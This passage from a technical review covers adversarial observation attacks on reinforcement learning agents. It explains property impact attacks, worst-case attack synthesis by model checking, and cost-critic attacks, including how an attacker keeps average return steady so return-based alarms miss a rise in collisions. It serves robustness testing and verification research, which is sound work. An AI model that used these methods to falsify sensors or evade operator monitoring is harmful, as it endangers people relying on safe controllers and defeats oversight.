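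- **Failed:** the level has dropped below 4, and the trap has failed at that step or later.

A run satisfies the formula if it stays in "committed" forever, or if it stays in "waiting" forever and the trap eventually holds permanently. The attacker looks for regions of the product where its reports can keep the taxi forever while meeting one of these conditions. The highest probability of the deadlock equals the highest probability of reaching such a region, because the attacker can hold the taxi there once it arrives. This reduces the formula to a reachability problem, which can be expressed as a reward of 1 on first entry.

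### What the impossibility results rule out

Several papers prove that rewards cannot express certain tasks, though most of these results concern rewards without memory. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot on a grid that must pick one direction and always move in it. If the state contains only the robot's coordinates, no reward function makes the four policies that do this better than all others. If the state also included the previous direction, a reward function could penalize every turn.

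Abel and colleagues also found a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a given task and finite environment, or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, so the failures are not limited to contrived examples.

Whether a reward can express a task also depends on what counts as expressing it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a reward that makes it optimal. They consider this too weak a test because training rarely finds the optimal policy, so they require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, including the bad ones.

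By that stricter test, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a fixed weighted sum. It cannot express "maximise return subject to a limit on cost", except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. It also cannot rank policies by safety first and use return only to break ties.

In the junction example, a robot that takes the shortcut 3.3% of the time and otherwise waits has a collision probability of 0.0099 and an average return of 0.28. A ranking that puts safety first places this policy above the planned route, whose collision probability is 0.01. The penalty C would have to exceed 77,000 to reproduce that order. Taking the shortcut slightly more often brings the two probabilities closer and requires an even larger penalty, so no single value of C ranks all such policies correctly.

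This result limits the designer, who cares about both return and safety. It also limits an attacker who wants to maximise collisions while keeping the return high enough to avoid detection. It doesn't limit an attacker who wants only to make one bad event more likely, since that attacker can rank every attack by the probability of the event.

A reward with memory can preserve the optimal policies for an omega-regular objective. These objectives cover every property of an infinite run that a finite automaton can check, including all of linear temporal logic. Alur and colleagues had proved that a reward machine that reads only labels, such as "petrol station", cannot always preserve the optimal policies. Le and colleagues showed that one that also reads the states and actions can. Their machine records which transitions have occurred to determine where a run could satisfy the objective forever.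 It can be exponentially large, but if the possible transitions are known in advance, it needs only about as many states as the automaton.

Expressing an objective as a reward doesn't make it easy to learn. Le and colleagues' algorithm finds an optimal policy eventually, but no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal one within a fixed number of samples when the transition probabilities are unknown. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, obtain a practical method by restricting the problem to objectives that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, mainly in environments where every state is reachable from every other. In those environments, the highest probability of satisfying such an objective under any policy is either 0 or 1. These restrictions are a poor fit for attacks on safety, because a robot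 usually cannot drive away from a serious crash, and the attacker wants to know how likely the crash is.

Gross and colleagues' claim therefore holds for the victim's reward and, when the formula depends on history, for any memoryless reward on the original states, but it doesn't hold for rewards in general. Some of their taxi queries don't need an automaton. For example, P(F(empty ∧ pass)), the probability of running out of fuel with a passenger on board, is the probability of reaching a labelled state.

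### What each attacker needs and what a monitor sees

A property-targeted attacker doesn't need to know the victim's reward, but it must recognise the relevant events, such as a collision or an empty tank, and track the automaton's state if the order of events matters. It must also be able to estimate how its reports change the probability of a violation. Gross and colleagues assume the attacker has a full model of the environment and the victim's weights, though they note that only FGSM requires the weights and that another attack could replace it.

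An attacker without a model has to learn from runs, and at first few runs contain a safety violation. On the planned route, the robot collides about once in 100 runs, so the attacker gets a reward of 0 from most of them. The victim's own reward usually varies much more, which makes it easier to learn from. The scarcity of violations is one reason to train the attacker on a safety cost or a robustness score instead of on violations.

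The attacks also differ in how easily an operator who monitors return would notice them. Making the robot wait reduces the return to 0 on every run, which a simple alarm would catch. The shortcut raises the average return from 8 to 8.4, which the operator could not reliably detect from the average alone, because its standard error over 100 runs is about 0.55. The number of collisions would rise from 1 to about 30.

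Liu and colleagues argue that real systems often have this weakness. Speed and progress are easy to measure continuously, while a safety signal may not change until the robot hits something. Operators also tend to set alarms for poor performance but not for unusually good performance. A car that arrives late attracts attention, but it is hard to decide how early an arrival must be to look suspicious. Liu and colleagues therefore call an attack stealthy if it does not lower the expected return, though they acknowledge that a stricter definition would also rule out raising it. An operator who examined the spread of returns at the junction would see that they had split into 12s and 0s.

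A reward-focused attack is enough to test safety when a violation lowers the return more than any other outcome. This is true if the collision penalty exceeds the threshold, or if every low-return outcome the attacker can cause is a violation. A walking robot might be such a case if it earns reward for each step it stays upright and cannot avoid walking.

An attack that minimises reward is a poor test of safety when the robot can fail harmlessly by stopping, turning back or arriving late. Jiang and colleagues make this point about a vehicle that misses its target without hitting an obstacle, and Liu and colleagues suggest that lower reward kept some of their simulated robots away from danger under the MAD attack. In the corridor, a robot that falls down the stairwell and one that never leaves square 1 both earn nothing, so an attacker who minimises return has no reason to prefer the fall.

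## Choosing which part of the observation to alter by its effect on the property

An attacker who can tamper with only one sensor has to decide which one. Gross and colleagues rank the features (individual coordinates) of the observation by how much a false value for each changes the property value. Their property impact attack then alters the top-ranked feature. They adapted it from a reward-focused method that uses trial runs.

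### The static reward impact map

*Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning with Static Reward Impact Map* (Chan, Wang and Yeung, 2020) ranks features by how much reward the victim loses when an attacker alters each one. For each feature, the attacker runs the victim in its environment N times, using FGSM to alter only that feature at every step, and averages the drop in return. These averages form the map, which the attacker completes before the attack. The attacker then alters only the feature with the largest average drop. The method can also treat a window of several features as one unit.

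Building the map requires no model of the environment, but it takes N runs for every feature. An image of 1,000 pixels, at 300 runs per pixel, takes 300,000 episodes. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) names the time needed to build the map as the method's limitation.

### Replacing the reward with a property

Gross and colleagues kept this outline but replaced the average drop in return with an exact change in probability. Their version of FGSM alters only feature i:

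ŝᵢ = sᵢ + ε · sign(∂J(θ, s, π(s)) / ∂sᵢ).

Every feature in their environments is a whole number, so ε is too. The attack has five steps:

1. COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain of the unattacked victim, and Storm computes the property value P.
2. COOL-MC builds a second chain in the same way, except that at every state it alters feature i before passing the observation to the network.
3. Storm computes the property value Pᵢ of the second chain.
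4. The property impact of feature i is the absolute difference |P − Pᵢ|.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for every feature, the attacker picks the one with the largest impact and alters it throughout the deployed victim's run.

The second chain can contain states that the unattacked victim never visits. Suppose the corridor robot starts on square 3 with the parcel on square 2, and the attacker alters the robot's reported square with ε = 2. Without an attack, the robot moves left and reaches the parcel. Under attack, FGSM lowers the reported square from 3 to 1, so the robot moves right, to square 4. There the attacker reports (2, 2), which puts the robot and the parcel on the same square. The victim never had to act on such an observation in training, because the episode ends when the robot reaches the parcel. If the robot moves left from square 4, it returns to square 3, where the attack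 sends it right again, and it repeats these two moves forever.

This attack cuts the probability of reaching the parcel from 1 to 0, so its impact on P(F parcel) is 1. Its impact on P(F fall) is 0, because the robot never falls in either chain. A reward impact map would give it the highest possible score, because the robot loses its whole reward. An attacker who wanted a fall could see from the property impact that this attack would not cause one, but could not see that from the reward map.

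### What the attacker must know

The attacker needs the full environment model and the victim's weights to rank the features, but to carry out the attack it only has to read the true state and overwrite one feature of the observation. The second chain contains every state that the attacked victim can reach, so the attacker could store a false value for each state and look it up during the run instead of computing a gradient. An attacker who controls only some of the sensors can rank just the features those sensors report.

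An attacker without a model could estimate each Pᵢ from trial runs, as Chan and colleagues estimated return. If the true probability is 0.19, an estimate from 300 runs has a standard error of about 0.023, which is small enough to detect the effect. An effect of 0.001 would be too small to detect with that many runs. No finite run can confirm that a taxi will drive around forever, one of the properties that Gross and colleagues target.

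### The Freeway check

Gross and colleagues checked the ranking of pixels by property impact against the older ranking by reward impact in their simplified Freeway game, where return and crossing probability coincide. Without an attack, the chicken always crosses. They estimated each pixel's reward impact from 300 sampled runs and computed its property impact with COOL-MC, using ε = 1 for both. Pixels along the chicken's path ranked highest on both measures, as they had in Chan and colleagues' Freeway map.

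This agreement suggests that the model-checking procedure works, but it doesn't show that property impact chooses better features than reward impact. The agreement is also approximate. The paper compares two heat maps scaled from 0 to 1, without a numerical measure of how closely they match. An estimate of the crossing probability from 300 runs has a standard error of up to 0.029, so small differences between pixels in the reward map may be noise.

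The conference version of the paper by Gross and colleagues gives a sample size of 300 for both maps. The earlier preprint gives it only for the reward map, which fits the method better because computing a property impact involves no sampling.

### Making a taxi fail in a chosen way

The taxi experiments use properties that the reward doesn't single out. The taxi's observation has ten features: its x and y coordinates, its fuel level, the coordinates of the passenger's location and destination, whether a passenger is on board, the number of completed jobs, and a flag called "done". The episode ends when the taxi completes two jobs or runs out of fuel. Without an attack, every failure Gross and colleagues looked for in this environment had a probability of 0.

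The taxi's penalties combine different failures into one total. In Gross and colleagues' conference version, the penalty is 1,500 for running out of fuel away from the petrol station and at least 21 for each step with an undelivered passenger. Driving aimlessly with a passenger for 72 steps is therefore penalized more than running out of fuel. A reward map uses this total to rank the parts of the observation once, whereas property impact ranks them separately for each kind of failure.

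Altering "done" by 1 at every step raised the probability of the deadlock, in which the taxi never delivers its second passenger, from 0 to 0.19. The taxi can only drive around forever if it keeps refuelling, so the attack has to disrupt the delivery while leaving other skills intact. FGSM on all ten features at once never caused the deadlock. The attack on "done" was also specific to this failure, since the probability of driving around forever without a passenger stayed at 0.

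The victim and the attack are both deterministic, so whether the deadlock occurs depends on chance events in the environment, most likely the random choice of the next passenger's location.

The paper doesn't explain why an incorrect value for "done" disrupts the taxi's behavior. If the flag marks the end of an episode, as its name suggests, it was always off when the taxi chose an action in training. The attack would then give the network an input unlike any it had trained on. In that case, an operator could easily block the attack by rejecting any observation in which the flag is on while the taxi is still driving.

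Other features had stronger effects on other failures:

- With x altered by 1, the taxi was certain to visit the petrol station and later run out of fuel before finishing its first job.
- On the queries about running out of fuel with or without a passenger, altering y by 2 had an impact of 1, while altering the fuel reading by 2 had an impact of only 0.25. The fuel gauge is the obvious sensor to falsify, but a false position did more damage.

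Gross and colleagues also found that the impacts on the petrol station query differed between budgets of ε = 1 and ε = 2. A larger budget doesn't always produce a larger impact, because this version of FGSM moves a feature by the full ε whenever the gradient is not zero. Raising ε from 1 to 2 therefore replaces a change of 1 with a change of 2, and the victim may handle the larger change better.

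The same budget also allows a larger relative change to some features than to others. A change of 1 covers the whole range of a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a passenger is on board, but only a tenth of the fuel scale. A ranking of features at a single ε therefore partly reflects how the designer encoded each one.

### Where the ranking goes wrong

The attacker uses the property to choose which feature to alter, but FGSM still sets the direction of the change, and it is designed only to move the victim away from its preferred action. At the junction from the previous section, suppose that raising a camera reading makes the robot wait and lowering it makes the robot take the shortcut, so that either change moves the robot off its planned route. If the loss rises faster when the reading goes up, FGSM raises the reading, the robot waits, and the collision probability falls from 0.01 to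 0, for an impact of 0.01. Lowering the reading would have raised the probability to 0.3, for an impact of 0.29.

The ranking therefore places the camera too low, and an attacker who chose the camera anyway would alter it in the harmless direction. Gross and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an impact of 0 is weak evidence that a policy is robust, because a different attack within the same budget could still succeed.

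The absolute difference can also lead the attacker to the wrong feature. Suppose that altering the robot's speed reading makes it take the shortcut on 2% of its visits to the junction and leaves the other visits unchanged. The collision probability becomes

0.98 · 0.01 + 0.02 · 0.3 = 0.0158,

so the impact is 0.0058. The camera's impact is larger, at 0.01, so an attacker who wants collisions picks the camera and makes the robot perfectly safe. Ranking features by Pᵢ − P instead of its absolute value would fix this. It would also suit the paper's own example of an attacker's goal, which is to increase the probability of a collision.

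This flaw doesn't affect the published attack results. A probability can't fall below 0, so an impact larger than the original value must be an increase. In the collision-avoidance environment, the original probability was 0.1 and the impact was 0.46, so the attack raised it to 0.56. All the taxi values started at 0 and could only rise. The sign is ambiguous only when the impact is no larger than either P or 1 − P, which is more likely for a victim that already fails fairly often.

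The attack's third weakness is that it alters only one feature, even though the budget allows it to alter all of them. In the corridor with ε = 1, the false report that sent the robot from (4, 3) into the stairwell was (3, 4), which changes both coordinates. Making only one of these changes gives (3, 3) or (4, 4). If the robot moves left after either report, each feature has an impact of 0 on P(F fall), although the two changes together make the fall certain.

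Checking pairs of features would catch such cases. The longest time reported for a taxi attack is 20 seconds, so checking all 45 pairs of the taxi's ten features would take about 15 minutes at that rate. An image of 1,000 pixels has almost 500,000 pairs, so checking them all would be impractical.

The attacker also alters the same feature for the whole run. Another survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), describes an older method, the Jacobian saliency map attack, which picks features separately for each input by measuring how strongly each one affects the network's outputs. Picking features for each input could help against the taxi, where the best feature to alter may change once the taxi has visited the petrol station. But a feature that strongly affects the network's outputs may have little effect on the property.

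One advantage of altering a single feature is that the attacker needs access to only one sensor. Another is that the victim still receives mostly correct information, so it keeps the skills that some failures require, such as refuelling during the deadlock.

### Later work with COOL-MC

Later work by Gross and colleagues uses the same before-and-after comparison mainly to explain policies. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) deletes all of the network's connections from one input feature and recomputes the property value. The network then acts as if that feature were always 0, so the deletion is equivalent to a crude observation attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

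In the collision-avoidance environment, Gross and Spieker report that deleting the x coordinate cut the probability of avoiding a collision for 100 steps from 0.68 to 0.25. In a stock-trading environment, deleting the selling price left the probability of avoiding bankruptcy at 1. The property impact attack had raised the probability of bankruptcy from 0 to 0.08 by altering the same feature by 1. The comparison is loose because the two papers trained their policies separately, but a constant false value can be harmless even when a false value that varies with the state is harmful.

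*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* uses deletion to rank 47 patient features by their effect on the probability of survival. The most important was the amount of intravenous fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The trained policy achieves a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in the model, and the lowest under any policy is 0.633. A victim under an observation attack still behaves like some policy in the same model, so no such attack could lower survival by more than about 0.242. The paper suggests using the property impact attack in future work to test the effect of noisy measurements.

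The original attack assumes that the victim always chooses the same action for the same observation. The method in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* verifies policies without this assumption, and the same change to step 2 would let an attacker rank features for a victim with a stochastic policy.

In March 2026, Gross and colleagues used COOL-MC to verify and explain policies for maintaining bridges, and another paper by Gross and colleagues did the same for policies for managing stocks of blood platelets. Neither paper changes how the attack ranks features or chooses the direction in which to alter them.

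Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for failures in teams of agents that are not under attack. They count an episode as a failure when its return falls below a threshold, partly because some of their environments have no other definition of failure. They acknowledge that this measure misses unsafe events that the reward barely penalises.

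## Computing the worst attack with a model checker

In the property impact attack, FGSM sets the direction of the change to the chosen feature, which can turn out to be harmless. A second method in the same paper by Gross and colleagues avoids this problem. It considers every false value the attacker could report for a feature and computes the worst-case property value, which is the highest probability of failure that any combination of reports could produce. If the attacker wants to make an event less likely, the worst-case value is the lowest probability of that event.

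### From false observations to a choice of actions

With a budget of ε, an attacker can report 2ε + 1 whole-number values for one feature, including the true one. The victim turns each resulting observation into an action, and the environment responds only to the action. Two reports that produce the same action therefore have the same effect, so the attacker is really choosing among the actions in the set

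Ω(s) = {π(ŝ) : ŝ is a permitted observation in state s}.

Gross and colleagues call Ω a permissive policy because it can allow several actions in a state, whereas an ordinary policy picks one. They took the idea from *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015), in which a controller deliberately allows several actions.

The computation has three steps:

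1. COOL-MC builds a model state by state, as it does for an unattacked victim, but in each state it gives the victim every permitted observation and follows all the resulting actions.
2. The result is a Markov decision process in which the attacker makes the choices. Storm computes the highest or lowest probability of the property.
3. For each state, the attacker notes which action Storm chose and stores a false observation that produces it.

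To compute the highest probability of reaching a bad state under attack, Storm solves the earlier equation but maximises over the actions in Ω(s) instead of over false observations. At the junction, Ω contains the planned route, waiting and the shortcut. The worst-case impact is therefore 0.29, compared with 0.01 for the property impact attack.

This method needs only the victim's answers, not its weights. The attacker can then carry out the attack by looking up each state in a table. For a property such as P(F≤100 collision), the table must also include the number of steps left, because the best report can depend on it. With one step left, only an immediate collision counts, but with 50 left, it might be better to steer the victim towards a busier area. For the taxi's deadlock query, the table must also include the state of the automaton that tracks the formula.

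Gross and colleagues had already used permissive policies to study imprecise sensors in their paper on COOL-MC. If a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the permissive policy includes every action the taxi would take at any of them. Storm then computes the best and worst probabilities of running out of fuel. The two probabilities were closer together when fewer levels were indistinguishable.

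### Why attacks on different states reinforce each other

Suppose a car is approaching a bend on a wet road. Without an attack, it brakes early, which causes a skid with probability 0.1. An attacker can use a false observation to make it brake late, which raises that probability to 0.8. In a skid, the action the car would take without an attack leads to a crash with probability 0.05, but the attacker can induce an action that raises this to 0.5. If the car doesn't skid, it gets round the bend safely.

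| States attacked | Probability of a skid | Probability of a crash in a skid | Overall probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Approach only | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Skid only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The model checker can work backwards from the skid, where the attacker chooses the larger of 0.05 and 0.5, which is 0.5. On the approach, the attacker compares 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 with 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 and makes the car brake late, because that gives the larger value.

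Attacking only the approach adds 0.035 to the probability of a crash, and attacking only the skid adds 0.045. Attacking both adds 0.395, almost five times the sum of the two. An attack that picks the harmless direction in one of the two states therefore loses most of its effect. This is one way a gradient attack can fall far short of the worst case, even if it succeeds in many states.

### (ε, α)-robustness

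Let P be the property value without an attack and P* the worst-case property value within a budget of ε. Gross and colleagues call a victim (ε, α)-robust for the property if

|P* − P| ≤ α.

The threshold α is the largest change the operator will accept. The car is robust only if α is at least 0.395.

The paper illustrates the definition with an environment of five states, numbered 0 to 4, and ε = 1. Without an attack, the victim never reaches state 2. If the attacker reports state 2 whenever the victim is in state 1, this single false report raises the probability of reaching state 2 from 0 to 1, so the victim is not robust for any α below 1.

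The definition measures how much an attack changes the probability, not how high the probability is, so a car that crashes on 30% of its trips whatever it observes is (ε, 0)-robust. An operator who needs a limit on crashes should compare P* itself with that limit. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses this kind of test for plans that leave several actions open. If the requirements hold under the worst choice of allowed actions, they hold for every strategy that uses only those actions.

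Gross and colleagues' definition also covers only attacks on one chosen feature. A victim can be robust to false values of each feature separately but fail when an attacker alters two at once, as the corridor robot did.

### How far the property impact attack falls short

Gross and colleagues compared the worst case with the property impact attack and with FGSM applied to the whole observation. In this table, "start" is the printed probability without an attack, and "highest" is the highest probability that an attack on the listed feature can produce. The last three columns give each attack's impact, the absolute change in probability.

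| Failure | Feature and ε | Start | Highest | Worst case, one feature | Property impact attack | FGSM, whole observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives forever with a passenger | done, 1 | 0.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives forever without a passenger | done, 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel, one query | fuel, 2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
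| Taxi runs out of fuel, other query | y, 2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel, two petrol station queries | x, 1 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collision | first obstacle's x, 1 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout | non-renewable output, 1 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Bankruptcy | selling price, 1 | 0.0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In every row, the worst case is necessarily at least as high as the result of the property impact attack, because the model checker computes it for the same feature and budget. The largest gaps are for bankruptcy, where the worst case is ten times as high, and for the taxi's fuel reading. An operator who relied on the property impact attack would have concluded that false selling prices were a minor risk.

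In the second row, the property impact attack had no effect. The worst-case method gives a value of 0, which also rules out every other attack on "done" within the budget, provided that the model is accurate.

The paper gives the same label to two fuel queries, one about running out with a passenger on board and the other about running out without one. The fuel and y rows must cover different queries, because FGSM is the same attack in both, altering the whole observation by 2, but its impact is 0 in one row and 1 in the other. The impacts of 0.25 and 1 therefore don't show that a false position is more dangerous than a false fuel reading. In the worst case, each makes the failure in its row certain.

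### Why FGSM can beat the "optimal" attack

In the collision and blackout rows, FGSM on the whole observation has a larger impact than the attack the paper calls optimal, because that attack is the worst case only for changes to one feature. In the collision task, the observation includes the coordinates of the robot and both obstacles and a flag called "done". FGSM could alter all of these, while the model checker altered only the first obstacle's x coordinate.

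Gross and colleagues gave all the attacks the same ε "for a fair comparison", but ε limits how much each feature changes, not how many features change. The worst attack on the whole observation would be at least as strong as any attack in the same row, so its impact would be at least 0.87 for collisions, 0.98 for blackouts and 0.44 for driving forever with a passenger.

FGSM's failures in other rows don't contradict this, because altering everything can destroy the skills that a particular failure requires.

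### Two starting values that don't fit

The collision and blackout rows are also inconsistent. The collision probability is listed as rising from 0.1 to 0.87, which is an impact of 0.77, but the printed impact is 0.86. The blackout probability is listed as rising from 0.2 to 0.97, which is also an impact of 0.77, but the printed impact is 0.95. The printed impacts would be correct if the starting probabilities were about 0.01 and 0.02.

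The printed 0.2 is impossible if the impacts are right, because an impact of 0.98 would raise the blackout probability from 0.2 to 1.18. Starting from 0.02, the probability would rise to exactly 1. The earlier COOL-MC paper also reports a blackout probability of 0.02 for a trained policy in this environment, though over 1,000 steps and possibly for a different policy. A missing zero in each starting value would explain the mismatch, which appears in both the preprint and the conference version.

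With the corrected values, the property impact attack raised the collision probability to about 0.47, not the 0.56 you would get from the printed starting value. It raised the blackout probability to about 0.41. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the attacks, but the victims were safer before the attack than the paper states.

### The cost of finding the worst case

For one feature, the victim has to process 2ε + 1 observations in each state, which is three for ε = 1 and five for ε = 2. If the attacker can alter n whole-number features at once, the number is

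(2ε + 1)ⁿ.

The taxi's ten features give 59,049 observations per state for ε = 1 and almost 10 million for ε = 2. For an image of 1,000 pixels with ε = 1, the number has 478 digits. Neighbouring states share many false observations, so storing the victim's outputs saves some computation, but it doesn't make large images manageable.

The attacker could avoid listing every observation by using a method that bounds the network's outputs over a range of inputs. Such a method might include some actions that no permitted observation can produce. Extra actions cannot lower the maximum, so the result would still be a valid upper limit on the probability of failure, but it might be higher than the true maximum.

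Memory also limits this method. The model must contain every action the attacker can induce, so it has at least as many transitions as the Markov chain for any single attack on the same feature. On an 11 × 11 collision-avoidance grid, the unattacked victim's chain has 1,771,561 states, one for every placement of the robot and two obstacles, and about 52 million transitions. COOL-MC took 65 minutes to build this chain, and Storm took 5 minutes to check it. If an attacker could induce any action in any state, Storm would have to check the full model, which has about 212 million transitions. Storm ran out of memory on the full model for a smaller, 10 × 10 grid.

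Gross and colleagues therefore recommend the property impact attack for larger environments, but time was not an obstacle for the worst-case method in the environments they tested. It took 65 seconds on the collision task, where the property impact attack took 213, and no more than 30 seconds on any other task.

The worst attack is harder to compute when the victim is slow to choose actions or when there are several victims. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model checking is computationally demanding when a language model chooses the actions, because each decision requires a prompt, a generated answer and a step to interpret it. Computing a worst-case attack would require several such decisions per state. In a team, the number of joint actions multiplies with each agent, so an attacker who can induce three actions in each of five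 agents has 3⁵ = 243 combinations. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) verifies teams under a fixed FGSM attack on each agent, which gives the exact effect of that attack but not the worst case.

### What happens if the model is wrong

The worst-case value is only as accurate as the model of the environment. If the model assumes that late braking causes a skid with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.9, then the worst-case probability of a crash is 0.45 instead of the computed 0.4. An operator who had set a limit of 0.4 would wrongly believe that the system meets it.

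The same error matters less to an attacker, whose stored false observations still make the car brake late, with a higher crash probability than expected. A larger error could lead the attacker to choose the wrong action in some states, but the attacker could discover this by testing the attack. The operator, however, cannot confirm a claim about every possible attack by testing some of them.

*Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021) lets the attacker change the environment's transition probabilities instead of the victim's observations. Its definition of a robust policy closely resembles (ε, α)-robustness and uses a set of allowed changes, a temporal logic formula and a limit δ. An operator could also account for errors in the model by treating the range of plausible transition probabilities as the set of allowed changes.

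### The same problem in control theory

Control theorists computed worst-case attacks on sensors before Gross and colleagues applied model checking to trained policies. *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks for Systems Modeled as Probabilistic Automata* (Meira-Góes, Kwong and Lafortune, 2019) studies a machine whose possible events have known probabilities. A supervisor reads the sensors and disables events that could lead to an unsafe state. The attacker controls some of the sensors and can delete their readings or insert false ones to maximise the probability that the machine reaches an unsafe state.

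In one example, a robot moves around a two-by-two grid with an obstacle in the corner diagonally opposite its starting square. From the start, it moves north or east with equal probability. From either square, the supervisor only lets it return to the start, so it never hits the obstacle.

The attacker can tamper only with the reading that reports a move east. When the robot moves east, the attacker deletes the reading, so the supervisor treats the robot as if it were still at the start and allows it to go north or east. The robot is already on the eastern edge, so its only allowed move is north, into the obstacle. If it first goes north instead, it returns and tries again. It eventually goes east, so it crashes with probability 1. With a second supervisor, which also keeps the robot safe without an attack, the highest crash probability is 1/2.

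Meira-Góes and colleagues convert the problem into a Markov decision process and solve it by linear programming, a method for optimising a sum under linear constraints. Each state's value must be at least as high as the value of every option open to the attacker. At chance steps, the value is the average over the outcomes, and in unsafe states it is 1. The program minimises the sum of the values, because the smallest values that satisfy all the constraints are the maximum probabilities of reaching an unsafe state. In the car example, the value of the skid must be at least 0.05 and at least 0.5, so the smallest possible value is 0.5. The value of the approach must be at least 0.05 and at least 0.4, so the smallest possible value is 0.4.

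This work differs from the attack on trained policies in two main ways. The control theorists limit which sensors the attacker can alter, but set no limit like ε on the size of a change. Their supervisor can also use past readings, whereas the policies Gross and colleagues attack respond only to the current observation. Gross and colleagues don't cite this earlier work.

The control theorists have also studied attackers who want to avoid detection. In *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which doesn't use probabilities, the attacker must drive the system into an unsafe state while sending only sequences of readings that could occur in normal operation. *Synthesis of Optimal Multiobjective Attack Strategies for Controlled Systems* (2022) assigns a cost to the attacker's actions and looks for the lowest-cost attack among those with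 the highest probability of success.

### Verified bounds for continuous states

COOL-MC needs a finite list of states, but a car's speed and position can take any value in a range. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) groups continuous states into regions. It divides each region into parts where the network chooses a single action, then calculates a region containing every state that action can lead to. In the resulting Markov decision process, the choice in each region is which part contains the true state. The highest probability of failure from a region in this process is an upper bound on the real probability from every starting state in that region.

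They tested the method on a balancing pole and on a pole mounted on a cart. In both tests, a fault repeated an action with probability 0.2. The method could look ahead only seven steps. For the balancing pole, it took about 50 minutes and produced up to 225,000 regions.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) describes a later version that handles victims that choose actions at random. A permissive policy is too crude for such victims because it would let the attacker choose a dangerous action every time, even if false observations could only raise the action's probability from 0.1 to 0.3. Bacci and Parker instead give each action a range of probabilities within a region and compute the worst result over all these ranges.

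The bounds can be loose. In one task, a network controls a car that starts 3 to 10 metres behind another. The upper bound on the probability of running past the car in front within seven steps varied from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape and size of the regions. The tightest bound took about two and a half hours to compute and the loosest took half an hour. For a bouncing ball, rectangular regions gave a bound of 0.63 in one test, while using octagonal regions showed in about the same time that failure was impossible within 20 steps.

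Neither paper includes an attacker, since the uncertainty is about the true state, which the network observes correctly. But the method could be adapted by enlarging each region by ε before working out which actions the network might choose, while still calculating the effects of those actions from the original region. This would give an upper bound on the worst-case property value for attacks on the whole observation. Any attack already carried out gives a lower bound. For example, if the best known attack causes a crash with probability 0.3 and the verified bound is 0.35, the worst-case probability is between those two values.

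## Attacks that follow an estimate of safety cost

Model checking and verified bounds need a mathematical description of the environment, which is available for few robots. Without one, an attacker can train a critic to predict the safety cost that will follow each action. The attacker then gives the victim the false observation that leads it to the action with the highest predicted safety cost.

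### The maximum-cost attack

Liu and colleagues introduced this method, the maximum-cost attack, in 2023. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected discounted safety cost if the victim takes action a in state s and receives only true observations from then on. In state s, the attacker reports

argmax over permitted ŝ of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q_c(s, a).

The critic evaluates the resulting action in the true state s, as in Zhang and colleagues' critic-based attack on reward. At the junction, the attacker makes the robot take the shortcut, which has the highest collision probability.

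When a robot's actions are continuous, the attacker can't compare them one by one, so it computes the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the observation, through both the critic and the victim's network. It then changes the observation in small steps that increase the predicted cost, as in PGD. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this search took less than 10 milliseconds. The attacker needs the victim's weights and a critic trained on the victim's behaviour.

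If the critic is exact and the search is perfect, this attack can't lower the expected cost. The attacker can always report the true observation, so the report it chooses must lead to at least as much expected cost. Perturbing only the first step therefore can't lower the expected cost. Perturbing the second step as well can't lower it either, and the same holds for every later step.

The attack can still fall well short of the worst case, because the critic predicts cost as if the perturbations stop after the current step. Suppose a false observation can send a car down a narrow lane or over a bridge. With true observations from then on, the car crashes with probability 0.1 in the lane and 0.05 on the bridge. With further false observations, the attacker could raise these probabilities to 0.2 in the lane and 0.9 on the bridge. The critic predicts a higher cost for the lane, so the attacker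 chooses the lane and causes a crash with probability 0.2 instead of 0.9.

### Tempting policies and the maximum-reward attack

Liu and colleagues' second attack uses the same search with a critic for the victim's reward, Q_r. The attacker reports

argmax over permitted ŝ of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q_r(s, a).

This maximum-reward attack steers the victim towards higher reward, which is dangerous because safe reinforcement learning deliberately gives up some reward to limit the safety cost.

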